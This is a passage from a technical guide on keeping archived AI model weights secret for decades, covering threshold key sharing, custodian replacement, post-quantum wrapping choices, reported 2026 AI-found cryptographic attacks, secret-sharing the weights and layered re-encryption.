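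Renewal works only if custodians destroy their old shares, since any three old shares can still recover the key. It doesn't protect against someone who has already seen the assembled key. A custodian who sends wrong values can also spoil the new shares, so the group has to test them before destroying the old ones. Smith and colleagues mention a version of the protocol that can add or remove custodians at each renewal.

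An archive that already keeps its wrapping key in HSMs can use a simpler method. Three custodians activate one of the HSMs, which splits the same key again with new random numbers. The complete key is in one place during the operation, but this adds little risk because that HSM already held it.

### Choosing k and n

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to void its 2025 election because it had set k equal to n. Three trustees each held a private key, and the voting software needed all three to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could count the votes on their own. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his key. Yung is one of the two cryptographers who formalized the mobile adversary, so expertise evidently does not prevent this kind of accident.

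The association announced the failure on 21 November 2025 and reran the vote. According to heise online's *WTF*, it lowered the threshold to two of three keys and promised a fixed procedure for handling them, and Yung resigned as trustee. The lower threshold allows two trustees to collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

To compare schemes, suppose that each share has an independent 5% chance of disappearing in a year, and that staff replace the missing ones at the end of the year. This is close to IANA's turnover, as if every departing volunteer had taken a share along. The chance that exactly m of n shares disappear in a year is C(n, m) × 0.05ᵐ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵐ, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m custodians from n. A 3-of-5 scheme fails if at least three disappear:

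10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.116% per year

Over 30 years this comes to 1 − (1 − 0.00116)³⁰, or about 3.4%. The table gives the same calculation for other schemes, along with the risk of theft if one thief has a 1% chance per year of stealing any given share.

| Scheme | Key lost within 30 years | Key stolen within 30 years, shares renewed yearly | Key stolen within 30 years, shares never renewed |
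|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 99% | 0.003% | 1.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 20% | 0.9% | 17% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.4% | 0.03% | 11.5% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 26.5% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.6% | 0.001% | 8.0% |
| 5 of 7 | 11% | under 0.0001% | 1.5% |

Adding two shares without changing the threshold cuts the risk of loss by a factor of almost 200 but more than triples the risk of theft. Raising the threshold increases the risk of loss and reduces the risk of theft. IANA's 5-of-7 rule for its backups prioritizes preventing theft over preventing loss, which makes sense because IANA can replace the key.

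The sample threat model for 50 models specified a 3-of-5 scheme and limited the risk of loss to 0.1%. At a loss rate of 5%, the scheme exceeds that limit, and the developer should choose 3-of-7 instead. Alternatively, it could keep five custodians and replace missing shares every month, which reduces the risk to about 0.03%. Working HSMs add protection because staff can issue new shares from them, but HSMs of the same make may fail together.

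Replacing missing shares promptly matters more than the number of shares. If nobody replaces them, the 3-of-5 scheme has a 93% chance of failing within 30 years, and the 3-of-7 scheme has an 83% chance.

### Losses that happen together

The table assumes that custodians lose their shares independently, but colleagues rarely do. A layoff can remove half a security team in a day. After an acquisition, the new owner may close an office or replace a whole department.

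Suppose that in one year out of 20, on average, a layoff or merger raises each share's chance of disappearing that year from 5% to 30%. The average over all years rises only to 6.25%, but the 30-year risk of losing the key rises from 3.4% to 24% for the 3-of-5 scheme, and from 0.02% to about 4% for 3-of-7.

Custodians should have different employers, offices and suppliers. In a 3-of-7 scheme, at most two custodians should work for the developer. The archive would then lose no more than two shares in a mass layoff there, and the developer's custodians could not recover the key by themselves. The other five could include a university, a law firm and a national library, with no organization holding more than two shares. Three outsiders could recover the wrapping key without the developer's consent, but they would still need the encrypted files. The outside custodians' contracts must also specify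 whose instructions to follow if the developer is sold or becomes insolvent.

Even a well-chosen group can become unavailable all at once. In April 2020, the pandemic kept the root-key volunteers from traveling. Four of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who stood in for them, as Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes. The ceremony covered nine months instead of the usual three so that the next one could be delayed. The plan worked, but for a time the staff held four keys when three were enough, so they could have activated the HSMs without any outsider.

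### Replacing a custodian

IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* requires crypto officers to keep serving until a successor takes over at a ceremony. IANA keeps a pool of approved substitutes and retires at most one long-serving officer per ceremony so that experienced people remain. Handover is not always possible. Dan Kaminsky, who held one of the seven recovery shares, died in 2021, and his successor's term began in 2022.

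A developer could use this procedure:

1. Keep at least two approved substitutes ready.
2. Have the personnel department, or the outside organization, tell the archivist about a custodian's departure before it takes effect.
3. Check the successor's background and explain the duties in person.
4. Hold a ceremony to renew all the shares, and give the successor the departing custodian's place.
5. Recover the key with the successor's share and two others, then destroy all the old shares in front of witnesses.
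6. Cancel the departing custodian's badge and logins, change any safe combinations that person knew, and update the inventory.

If a custodian dies or disappears, the others should start at step 3 immediately. Staff should treat the missing share as stolen until they find it.

People who leave may take more than a share with them, and the right response depends on what they had.

| What the person had | What staff should do |
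|---|---|
| One share | Renew all the shares |
| A password or safe combination | Change it |
| The whole wrapping key | Re-wrap the data keys; if the person could have copied the old wrapped keys, re-encrypt the weights too |
| A data key | Re-encrypt that model |
| Knowledge of the sites and procedures | Assume that attackers may learn it, and move anything that depends on secrecy |

Re-encryption protects only the copies that the archive still controls. If someone has already taken both the encrypted files and the key, staff cannot make those files secret again.

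Barker and Barker recommend marking a departed person's records as inactive instead of deleting them, and not reusing the person's identifier for a while. In their example, John Wilson retires on a Friday, and his son John Wilson joins the following Monday. If the son were given his father's old identifier, he might also get his father's access.

### Emergency recovery and the yearly drill

An emergency recovery is needed when no working HSM holds the wrapping key. The developer should decide in advance who may request one, who must approve it and who will hear about it afterwards.

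IANA asks its recovery shareholders to prove once a year that they still have their shares. This catches lost shares, but it does not show that the remaining ones can actually restore a key. A yearly drill tests the whole procedure:

1. Ask every custodian to check the seal and number on the bag, then open it and compare the share's hash with the signed list.
2. Draw three custodians by lot, and treat the others as unreachable.
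3. Put someone in charge who did not run the previous drill, and allow only the written instructions.
4. Restore the wrapping key to a spare HSM of a type that is still on sale.
5. Decrypt the data key of one randomly chosen model, use it to decrypt one of that model's weight files, and compare the file's hash with the manifest.
6. Erase the keys and the decrypted file from the test equipment.
7. Renew all the shares, replace any that were missing, and record how long everything took and what went wrong.

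The third step shows whether the archive depends on one person's memory. If the new leader has to call a former colleague, staff should correct the instructions while that colleague can still be reached.

### Destroying the key

Staff destroy a wrapping key after replacing it, or when the developer decides to delete the models. They should not destroy a replaced key until the new one has unwrapped every data key at every site. IANA keeps a replaced root key for 30 days and then destroys it at the next ceremony at each site.

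Barker and Barker advise staff to record who holds each copy of a key when they make it, so that every copy can be found later. They also warn that ordinary deletion may leave traces of a key, so staff may have to overwrite the storage several times. Retired hardware security modules (HSMs) need the same care, and IANA's page *DNSSEC Information* listed two for destruction at the ceremony on 12 August 2026.

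With a 3-of-7 scheme, the custodians can destroy the key without accounting for every share. Once they have destroyed the copies in the HSMs and any five current shares, the remaining two reveal nothing about the key. The same applies to each older set they failed to destroy after a renewal.

The archivist should keep the destroyed key's entry in the inventory, including its identifier, its dates, and a list of the models it protected. If a copy of the key turns up years later, the entry will show which models are at risk.

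## Protecting the weights from attackers who copy now and decrypt later

A thief who cannot get the keys may still copy the encrypted files and wait until someone can break the encryption, an attack security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later." In *POTSHARDS*, Storer and colleagues give the example of DES, the US standard cipher of the 1970s. Experts considered a DES message secure in 1976, but by 1999 a codebreaker who had kept a copy could read it in less than a day without stealing the key.

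Once an attacker has copied the encrypted weights, the owner cannot change that copy. Re-wrapping the data key or re-encrypting the weights protects only what is still in the archive. Destroying the data key also fails if the attacker took a wrapped copy of it and can eventually unwrap it. A developer that archives a model in 2026 therefore has to choose encryption that will withstand attackers in the 2050s.

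*NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

### Why the wrapping is weaker than the cipher

A thief who has copied both the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key can attack either one. The encryption on the weights is harder to break, even with a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers.

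The best general quantum attack on a cipher such as AES is Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996. It finds the right key among N possibilities in about √N steps. AES-256 has 2^256 possible keys, so the search takes about 2^128 steps, or 3 × 10^38. A quantum computer that performed a billion of these steps per second would need about 10^22 years. Splitting the search among a million such computers would make it only a thousand times faster.

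The margin is much smaller with 128-bit keys. The same imaginary machine would need about 600 years, and a million of them would need about seven months. An archive should therefore use AES-256 throughout, including for its wrapping keys.

The public-key method RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number, and elliptic-curve methods rely on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve both efficiently. Longer keys help little, because Shor's algorithm takes only about eight times as long when the length of an RSA key doubles.

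Suppose a developer's training center wraps data keys with an RSA public key. A thief copies the encrypted weights, the wrapped data keys and the public key. Decades later, he runs Shor's algorithm on the public key to calculate the private key, unwraps the data keys and decrypts every model without having to break AES.

The same danger arises when a data key crosses a network, because secure internet connections have long used elliptic curves to agree on their encryption keys. Someone who records the connection can later recover whatever it carried. If the developer sends only encrypted weights this way and moves the data key separately, the attacker will recover only AES ciphertext.

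Storing the wrapped data keys separately from the weight files also helps, because an attacker then has to steal from two places. The wrapped keys for a hundred models take up well under a megabyte, so several custodians can keep copies in their safes.

### Mosca's inequality over 30 years

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether an organization is switching to new encryption early enough. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the switch will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the current encryption. The organization is too late if

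x + y > z

If the switch to new encryption is y years away, the last files encrypted with the old method must stay secret for x years after that. If the old encryption is broken less than x + y years from now, anyone who copied those files can read them too soon.

If an archive needs 30 years of secrecy and takes two years to switch, the sum is 32 years. Counting from December 2026, RSA and elliptic curves would have to remain unbroken until 2058. The table shows what would happen if they were broken in 2041, an arbitrary date that makes z equal to 15.

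| Years of secrecy needed (x) | Years to switch (y) | Old encryption must last until | Years of secrecy lost if it breaks in 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2033 | 0 |
| 15 | 2 | 2043 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 2056 | 15 |
| 30 | 2 | 2058 | 17 |
| 30 | 5 | 2061 | 20 |

Switching faster prevents only part of the loss for a long-lived secret. Even a developer that switched today would lose 15 years of secrecy for any model already copied. Models that need to stay secret only until competitors publish better ones are much safer, so a developer should set x separately for each model.

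An archive can make y very short because re-wrapping is quick. Most of the work is finding and destroying every old wrapped copy, including those on offline drives. Replacing the old copies protects the models that nobody has yet copied.

z is the hardest number to estimate. Steven Bellovin writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that predictions of when big enough quantum computers will exist, or whether they ever will, vary widely. Until recently, z mostly meant the time until such a machine exists. In 2026, AI systems began finding new attacks on the mathematics itself, some of which may not need a quantum computer.

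### The July attacks on HAWK and shortened AES

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found with human direction. The more serious one was on HAWK, a digital-signature method that NIST was considering as an additional post-quantum standard. Post-quantum methods are public-key algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Claude found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics, and CyberScoop reported that this halved HAWK's effective key strength, so its keys would have to double in size. Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June.

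HAWK signs data and does not encrypt it, so the attack exposes no stored weights. It does show that a recent favorable review guarantees little. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST had advanced HAWK to the third round of its selection process in May, and HAWK was the only one of the nine candidates built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

The other attack was on a shortened version of AES. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, and the attack covers seven rounds of AES-128. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as before. The attacker must get the key's owner to encrypt about 2^105 blocks of text that the attacker has chosen. A thief who copies a 100 TB archive gets fewer than 2^43 blocks and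 did not choose the text in any of them.

The full cipher therefore keeps its security margin, though nobody has proved it secure. Smith and colleagues point out that experts trust AES because two decades of attempts have produced no practical attack. Proving any such cipher secure would settle P versus NP, an open problem in computer science.

### Anthropic's lattice research of 30 November

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. They include ML-KEM, which two parties use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both rely on lattices.

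An ML-KEM public key amounts to a long list of equations such as 14a + 3b + 9c ≈ 6 (mod 17), where a, b and c are part of the private key and each right-hand side is off by a small random error. Anyone could solve exact equations by the elimination method taught in school, but here each step of elimination increases the total error until the answer can't be recovered. To keep the keys short, ML-KEM builds its equations from blocks of numbers with a repeating algebraic pattern, which gives what mathematicians call a structured lattice.

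On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, one of which describes a new quantum attack that exploits this pattern. The company had shared the work two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains the attack.

The attack's running time depends on the size of each structured block, n, and the number of blocks, k. ML-KEM fixes n at 256 and uses a k of 2, 3 or 4, depending on the security level. When k stays fixed and n grows, the time grows roughly as n^(log n), much more slowly than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected. But the exponent also contains a factor that grows with k, and the constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more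 than 2^1000 quantum operations. Without the k factor and the constants, the attack would take 256^8, or 2^64, steps, which would be alarming.

The attack on ML-KEM currently makes no difference to an archive that uses AES-256. A thief with a quantum computer could search for the data key directly in 2^128 steps, which is infeasible but would still take far less computation than the attack on ML-KEM.

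The long-term risk depends on whether someone can shrink the other factors. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on improving the part that involves k. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reported that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

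Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises current users of ML-KEM to do nothing for now, arguing that a mistake in a hurried replacement is the greater danger. Just before the papers appeared, Aaronson (2026) argued in *Now It Can Be Told* that NIST should have accepted larger keys in exchange for lattices without the repeating pattern. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on those unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers some of Anthropic's other results evidence in favor of using them.

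Aaronson's argument is especially strong for archives. An archive wraps only a few dozen keys a year, so key size matters less than it does for a busy web server that exchanges keys millions of times a day. FrodoKEM, a method that uses unstructured lattices, needs about 22 KB for each wrapped key, compared with 1.6 KB for the strongest version of ML-KEM. For a hundred models with 200 TB of weights, FrodoKEM's wrapped keys would take up about 2 MB.

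Other work has also affected confidence in lattices. CIRG mentions slightly better attacks that run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. In August, Daniel Simon announced a much faster quantum attack on lattices, but three other researchers soon proved his algorithm cannot work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Replacing an archive's algorithm after every such announcement would lead to many needless changes.

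### The undisclosed weaknesses announced in December

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, NSA and two other US government bodies revealed that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

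The public clues point to elliptic curves. Schneier quotes the NSA telling operators to look for all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this that someone had weakened the widely used 256-bit curves. Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense that an attack takes less work than expected. Bellovin notes in the same SMBlog post that the NSA still accepts RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, which suggests that the AI systems had not made progress on factoring. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, nevertheless advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

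The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat is less comforting for an archive than for most users. Suppose, for illustration, that the new attack reduces the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^90. A machine that performs 10^15 steps per second would still need 39,000 years. But if attackers' computing power doubles every two years, the same attack would take 14 months in 2056, without a quantum computer.

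Official advice on encryption also changes while secrets still need protection. Bellovin recalls that the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, and ten years later told those who had not yet moved to save their money for post-quantum methods. A secret encrypted in 2005 that must be kept for 30 years needs protection until 2035.

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December by telling organizations to speed up their switch to post-quantum methods. A developer with an archive should check its wrapped keys, cloud key services, HSM backups and past network transfers for any use of RSA or elliptic curves to protect a data key or wrapping key. The developer's next step depends on what a thief could have copied.

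| What a thief may already have | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| Encrypted weights only | Keep the data key safe; the thief has to break AES-256 |
| A data key sent or wrapped with an old method, but no weights | Re-encrypt the weights under a new data key and destroy the old files |
| Both | Nothing for that copy; record that the model may become readable |

### Choosing how to protect the data key

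The simplest way to avoid public-key cryptography is to wrap the data keys with AES-256 and carry the keys by hand. Symmetric wrapping can leave any machine able to add a model holding a key to the whole archive. The developer can avoid this by giving the training center only the data key for the model it is about to deposit. An intruder there gains nothing new from that key, because the center already has the model's unencrypted weights.

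1. At the archive, an HSM generates a data key and wraps it under the AES-256 wrapping key.
2. Staff copy the wrapped key to a second site and check that an HSM there can unwrap it.
3. The first HSM splits the data key into two parts, each useless alone, and two employees carry them separately to the training center.
4. A disconnected computer at the center combines the parts, encrypts the weights and erases the key.
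5. Staff take the encrypted drives to the storage sites, then decrypt one file to confirm that the archive has the right key.

If an employee loses part of the data key in transit, the archive generates a new key. No data is lost, because nobody has encrypted anything with the first key yet. Staff must also check how their HSMs exchange backup keys, since some devices use RSA or elliptic curves for this.

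Hand-carrying suits a developer that retires ten models a year, but one that makes frequent deposits from distant sites may prefer ML-KEM. The training center uses the archive's public key to generate a fresh 32-byte secret and a message from which only the archive's private key can recover it. The center encrypts the data key with the secret, then erases the secret. CIRG recommends the highest security level an application can support. For an archive, that is ML-KEM-1024, which adds a few hundred bytes per model over the lower levels.

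Schneier was surprised that the NSA recommended a rapid switch to newer algorithms, because they have had less study and may be more vulnerable to AI systems. A hybrid guards against that possibility by generating one secret with each of two methods and hashing both secrets together to produce the key that encrypts the data key. An attacker then has to break both methods. If a developer instead encrypts the data key separately under each method, an attacker has to break only the easier one.

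Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network, usually in a hybrid with an older algorithm. The older algorithm protects against any flaw in ML-KEM that ordinary computers could exploit. It adds nothing once a large quantum computer exists, so this combination is a poor choice for a secret that must last 30 years.

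An archive should combine methods that are unlikely to share a weakness that quantum computers could exploit. One candidate is HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. NIST selected it in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM and expects to finish the standard in 2027, according to *Cryptography & Security*. If two methods each had an independent 10% chance of failing within 30 years, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The true figure is probably higher, because the same advance in AI could help break both.

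For most archives, the best arrangement is to combine ML-KEM with a 32-byte secret that staff carry to the training center once. The center hashes this secret with a fresh ML-KEM secret for every deposit. To decrypt a copied deposit, an attacker would have to break ML-KEM and also obtain the carried secret, for example by stealing it from the center. This is almost as secure as carrying keys by hand for each model, but it takes only one trip, and the center still cannot open earlier deposits.

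### Splitting the weights themselves

All these methods depend on AES-256 remaining secure. A developer could avoid that dependence by splitting the weight files themselves with Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, as it would split a key, instead of encrypting them.

Storer and colleagues built POTSHARDS, a system based on this principle, in 2007. It splits each file in two stages, one for secrecy and one so that the owner can recover the file when some pieces are unavailable, and sends the pieces to independently managed archives. The owner normally keeps an index of which pieces belong together. Each piece also contains a hint that narrows the next piece down to a small group of candidates, so an owner who loses the index can try the combinations with the archives' help. A thief would have to steal many wrong pieces and would be more likely to attract attention.

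The prototype processed 2.5 to 5 megabytes per second, so one machine would take 4.6 to 9.3 days to process a 2 TB model. The work is easy to divide among many machines, and modern processors are much faster.

Smith and colleagues consider secret sharing impractical at scale because every share is as large as the original. Mathematicians have proved that perfect secrecy requires shares this large. The objection is decisive for archives of many exabytes, since splitting just one exabyte into five shares would take 250,000 drives of 20 TB each.

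An archive of a hundred 2 TB models takes up 200 TB. Splitting it into five secret shares, each as large as the archive, takes 1,000 TB, or 50 drives of 20 TB. Three ordinary encrypted copies take 30 drives. If any three shares are enough to recover the weights, both arrangements survive the loss of two sites. Storage cost is therefore no reason for an AI developer to reject secret sharing.

Renewing the shares is harder. If each share has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the 30-year risk without renewal is 11.5%, the same as for a split key. Renewing every five years reduces it to about 0.65%, but for each renewal, each of the five sites has to send 200 TB to each of the others, 4 petabytes in all. At 10 gigabits per second, each site would need more than a week to send its part.

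For a rough comparison with encryption, if three sites each hold an encrypted copy and have the same 1% yearly risk of theft, the thief has a 60% chance of copying the weights at least once in 30 years. He can read them only if someone also breaks the encryption in time.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can read the weights within 30 years |
|---|---|
| Five shares, never renewed | 11.5% |
| Five shares, renewed every five years | 0.65% |
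| Three encrypted copies, 20% chance of a break | 12% |
| Three encrypted copies, 5% chance of a break | 3% |
| Three encrypted copies, 1% chance of a break | 0.6% |

Unrenewed shares are worth the trouble only if the encryption has at least a roughly one-in-five chance of failing. Regularly renewed shares are better than encryption if that chance is above about 1%. Nobody can estimate AES-256's chance of failing that precisely, and cautious people will disagree about whether it is above 1%.

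A developer can avoid the choice by encrypting the weights first and splitting the encrypted files. A thief would then have to steal three shares and break the encryption. The shares take up the same space as before, but the owner again has a key that could be lost. This is a reasonable extra precaution for the ten high-risk models in the sample threat model, since each site would need only one 20 TB drive. For the other models, AES-256 with a well-wrapped key is enough.

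### Shares in transit and other remaining weak points

Smith and colleagues warn that a thief may find it easier to steal shares on the way to the sites than from the sites themselves. If the developer sends the shares over ordinary secure internet connections, anyone who records three of the transfers could recover the weights by later breaking the connections' encryption, even if no site ever lost a drive. Renewal carries the same risk, because someone with three old shares and a recording of the messages that updated them can calculate the new shares.

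Researchers have proposed encrypting shares in transit with keys from quantum key distribution, which uses physics to detect eavesdropping. Smith and colleagues note that it needs special infrastructure and is not yet mature or practical. Couriers are simpler for an archive of this size. Delivering five shares for each of a hundred models means moving 50 drives, with a different courier for each site. A complete renewal means moving 200 drives, or 20 if the developer splits only its ten high-risk models.

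The random numbers are a weakness that is easier to overlook. A three-of-five scheme needs two random values for every value in the original, so splitting 200 TB of weights takes 400 TB of random data. Ordinary software produces this much by stretching a short random seed with a cipher, often AES. The secrecy of the shares would then depend on the cipher staying unbroken, which is the assumption the developer wanted to avoid. Someone who broke the generator could recover the weights from fewer than three shares. A hardware source that produced random data from physical noise at 100 megabytes per second would need 46 days to supply all 400 TB, but less than five days to supply enough for the ten high-risk models.

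The computer that does the splitting handles the complete weights, so staff should disconnect it from all networks and wipe it afterwards. If the developer splits unencrypted weights, any three storage sites can together reconstruct the models without a key custodian, so the organizations that run the sites need the same vetting, independence and contracts as the custodians.

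## Replacing encryption as it ages

The owner of an archive can do nothing about encrypted weights that a thief has already copied, but staff can still change the encryption on every copy that remains. Over 30 years they will probably have to do so more than once. The work has six steps:

1. List every algorithm and key that the archive depends on.
2. Decide in advance which events will trigger a change.
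3. When one of them happens, choose between re-wrapping the data keys and re-encrypting the weights.
4. Make the change without touching the old copies.
5. Decrypt the new copies and compare the weights with the hashes recorded at retirement.
6. Destroy the old keys and the old copies.

### Listing the algorithms and keys

In the memorandum *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, White House budget director Vought (2026) tells US federal agencies to keep a continuously updated inventory of their cryptography. He recommends automated tools because agencies have too many systems to search by hand. An archive has only a few machines, so its staff can compile the inventory themselves. It should cover more than the weight files, since other parts of the archive also rely on encryption or digital signatures.

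| Where the archive uses cryptography | Typical algorithm | What an attacker could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | AES-256 | Read any model they had copied |
| Wrapped data keys | AES-256 or ML-KEM | Unwrap the data keys without the wrapping key |
| Backups between HSMs | RSA or elliptic curves in some devices | Obtain the wrapping key |
| Software updates for HSMs | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Install malicious software in the HSM |
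| Staff badges and logins | RSA or elliptic curves | Enter a storage site as an employee |
| Manifests | ML-DSA signatures | Forge a manifest |

The signature check on software updates can be the hardest part of an HSM to fix. An HSM accepts an update only if the maker's signature is valid, and the method for checking the signature may be built into the hardware. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Before buying an HSM, a developer should ask how the maker signs updates and whether an update can add new algorithms.

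Vought also asks agencies to choose algorithms in a settings file instead of fixing them in the program, so staff can switch algorithms without new software. Each encrypted file in an archive also needs a label identifying the cipher, its settings and the data key. Without the label, an archivist in 2050 might have the right key and still not know how to use it.

### Deciding what triggers a change

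Not every published attack on a cipher is a reason to replace it. In 2011 the cryptographers Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found an attack on the full AES-256 that is about three times as fast as trying every key. The attack still takes more than 2^254 steps, so nobody needed to re-encrypt anything because of it.

A developer can set numerical thresholds in advance for replacing a cipher. For example, it could plan a replacement within a year if an attack on AES-256 needs fewer than 2^128 steps, and start the emergency plan if an attack needs fewer than 2^100. At 10^15 steps per second, 2^100 steps take about 40 million years. If computing power doubles every two years, they would still take about 1,200 years in 2056, so the second threshold leaves room for the attack to improve before it becomes practical.

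Some triggers for replacement don't depend on mathematics, such as a missing key share, a data key that may have leaked, an HSM that its maker will stop supporting, or NIST withdrawing approval for an algorithm. If experts disagree about a new attack, the developer should ask at least two outside cryptographers before acting.

### When re-wrapping is enough

Re-wrapping the data key is enough when only the protection around it is weak and nobody else could have obtained the key. Otherwise, staff have to re-encrypt the weights.

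| What happened | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| An HSM is going out of support | Re-wrap |
| The wrapping algorithm is weak, and nobody could have copied the wrapped data keys | Re-wrap, then destroy every old wrapped copy |
| The wrapping algorithm is weak, and someone may have copied the wrapped data keys | Re-encrypt under new data keys |
| A data key may have leaked | Re-encrypt that model under a new data key; the same cipher will do |
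| The cipher on the weights is weak | Re-encrypt everything with a different cipher |

The second and third rows differ only in whether someone may have copied the wrapped keys. If staff cannot tell from the archive's records, they should assume that someone did.

An archive that receives new models under ML-KEM can reduce its future work by re-wrapping each data key with AES-256 on arrival and destroying the ML-KEM version. If ML-KEM later fails, only deposits that someone copied in transit are at risk. An archive can do this despite Vought's advice that agencies avoid protocols based on symmetric keys. Such protocols are awkward for a large agency because everyone who communicates has to share a secret beforehand, but an archive that wraps keys for its own later use does not have that problem.

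In its December guidance, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a temporary alternative for systems that cannot yet switch (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). This may be reasonable for a message that matters for a few months, but it is a poor way to wrap a key that must stay secret until the 2050s.

### Adding a new cipher over the old one

Replacing one cipher with another exposes the weights while they are decrypted. *Securing Digital Archiving Systems Against Mass Breaches and Long-Term Security Degradation* (Sabry, 2023) describes ArchiveSafe LT, a design that avoids this by leaving the old encryption in place. A file starts with two layers of encryption that use different ciphers. If one cipher becomes insecure, the owner adds a third layer over the existing two. To read the file, the owner removes the layers in reverse order.

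The file stays secret until an attacker has broken every layer of encryption. Sabry requires at least two secure layers at all times, so that if one fails, another still protects the file while the owner responds. In Sabry's tests, ArchiveSafe LT took 14% to 33% of the processing time of archives based on secret sharing and used less than a third of the storage space.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

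- **Separate keys.** Many ciphers work by combining the data with a stream of pseudorandom bits, in such a way that combining it with the same stream again restores the original. Two layers with the same cipher, key and starting value would cancel out and leave the weights unencrypted.
- **Varied wrapping.** Suppose an archive encrypts its weights with AES-256 and ChaCha20, a widely used cipher of a different design, but wraps both data keys with AES-256 alone. A thief who has the wrapped keys and can break AES then has everything. The archive should wrap the keys in two layers as well.
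- **A prompt response.** The owner has to notice that a cipher has failed and add a layer before the others fail too.
- **No old copies in the wrong hands.** Sabry acknowledges that the system cannot protect a copy with the older layers if an attacker keeps it until all of them are broken.

The last condition is a reason to use two layers of encryption from the beginning, each with a different cipher. If each cipher had an independent 5% chance of failing within 30 years, a copy stolen on the first day would have a 5% chance of becoming readable in that time with one layer and a 0.25% chance with two. The benefit is smaller if the ciphers share a weakness, but a second layer barely increases file size, so it is worth having for the models that would be most dangerous if stolen.

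Each layer also adds a key that the owner can lose. For a hundred models with three layers each, the data keys total only 9,600 bytes, and staff can re-wrap them together. The archive also needs working software for every cipher it has used and not removed.

In one version of Sabry's scheme, the owner downloads the archive to add a layer of encryption, and in the other, the storage provider adds it. The provider receives only the new layer's key, so it cannot read the files. A developer with three storage sites could use the second version to add a layer at each site without moving drives or decrypting weights.

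Layering is therefore usually the better first response to a weak cipher or a leaked data key. Staff can remove the accumulated layers and re-encrypt the model later, when they have to decrypt it for another purpose such as a restart test.

### How long the computers need

Both re-encryption and layering require staff to read and rewrite every file. Smith and colleagues estimated how long this would take at large scientific archives by dividing each archive's data by its read speed. Writing at least doubles the time, because it is often slower than reading and staff have to check the result. Serving an archive's normal users at the same time can easily double it again. The last column multiplies their estimates by four to account for both.

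| Archive | Size | Reading speed per day | Time to read | With writing and normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 80 PB | 400 TB | 6.75 months | 27 months |
| ECMWF, a European weather center | 37.9 PB | 120 TB | 10.35 months | 41 months |
| CERN, the particle physics laboratory | 230 PB | 909 TB | 8.3 months | 33 months |

ECMWF has the least data of the three but would take longest, because its equipment reads slowly relative to the size of the collection. At any of these archives, a broken cipher would leave some files with weak encryption for years.

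An archive of a hundred retired models is hundreds of times smaller. One tape drive running at 400 megabytes per second can read 200 TB in 5.8 days. With four drives, staff can read the old copy on one while writing three new copies on the others, then check all three at once. The whole job takes about 12 days. The archive has no normal users to serve, so the second doubling does not apply.

### What slows the work down

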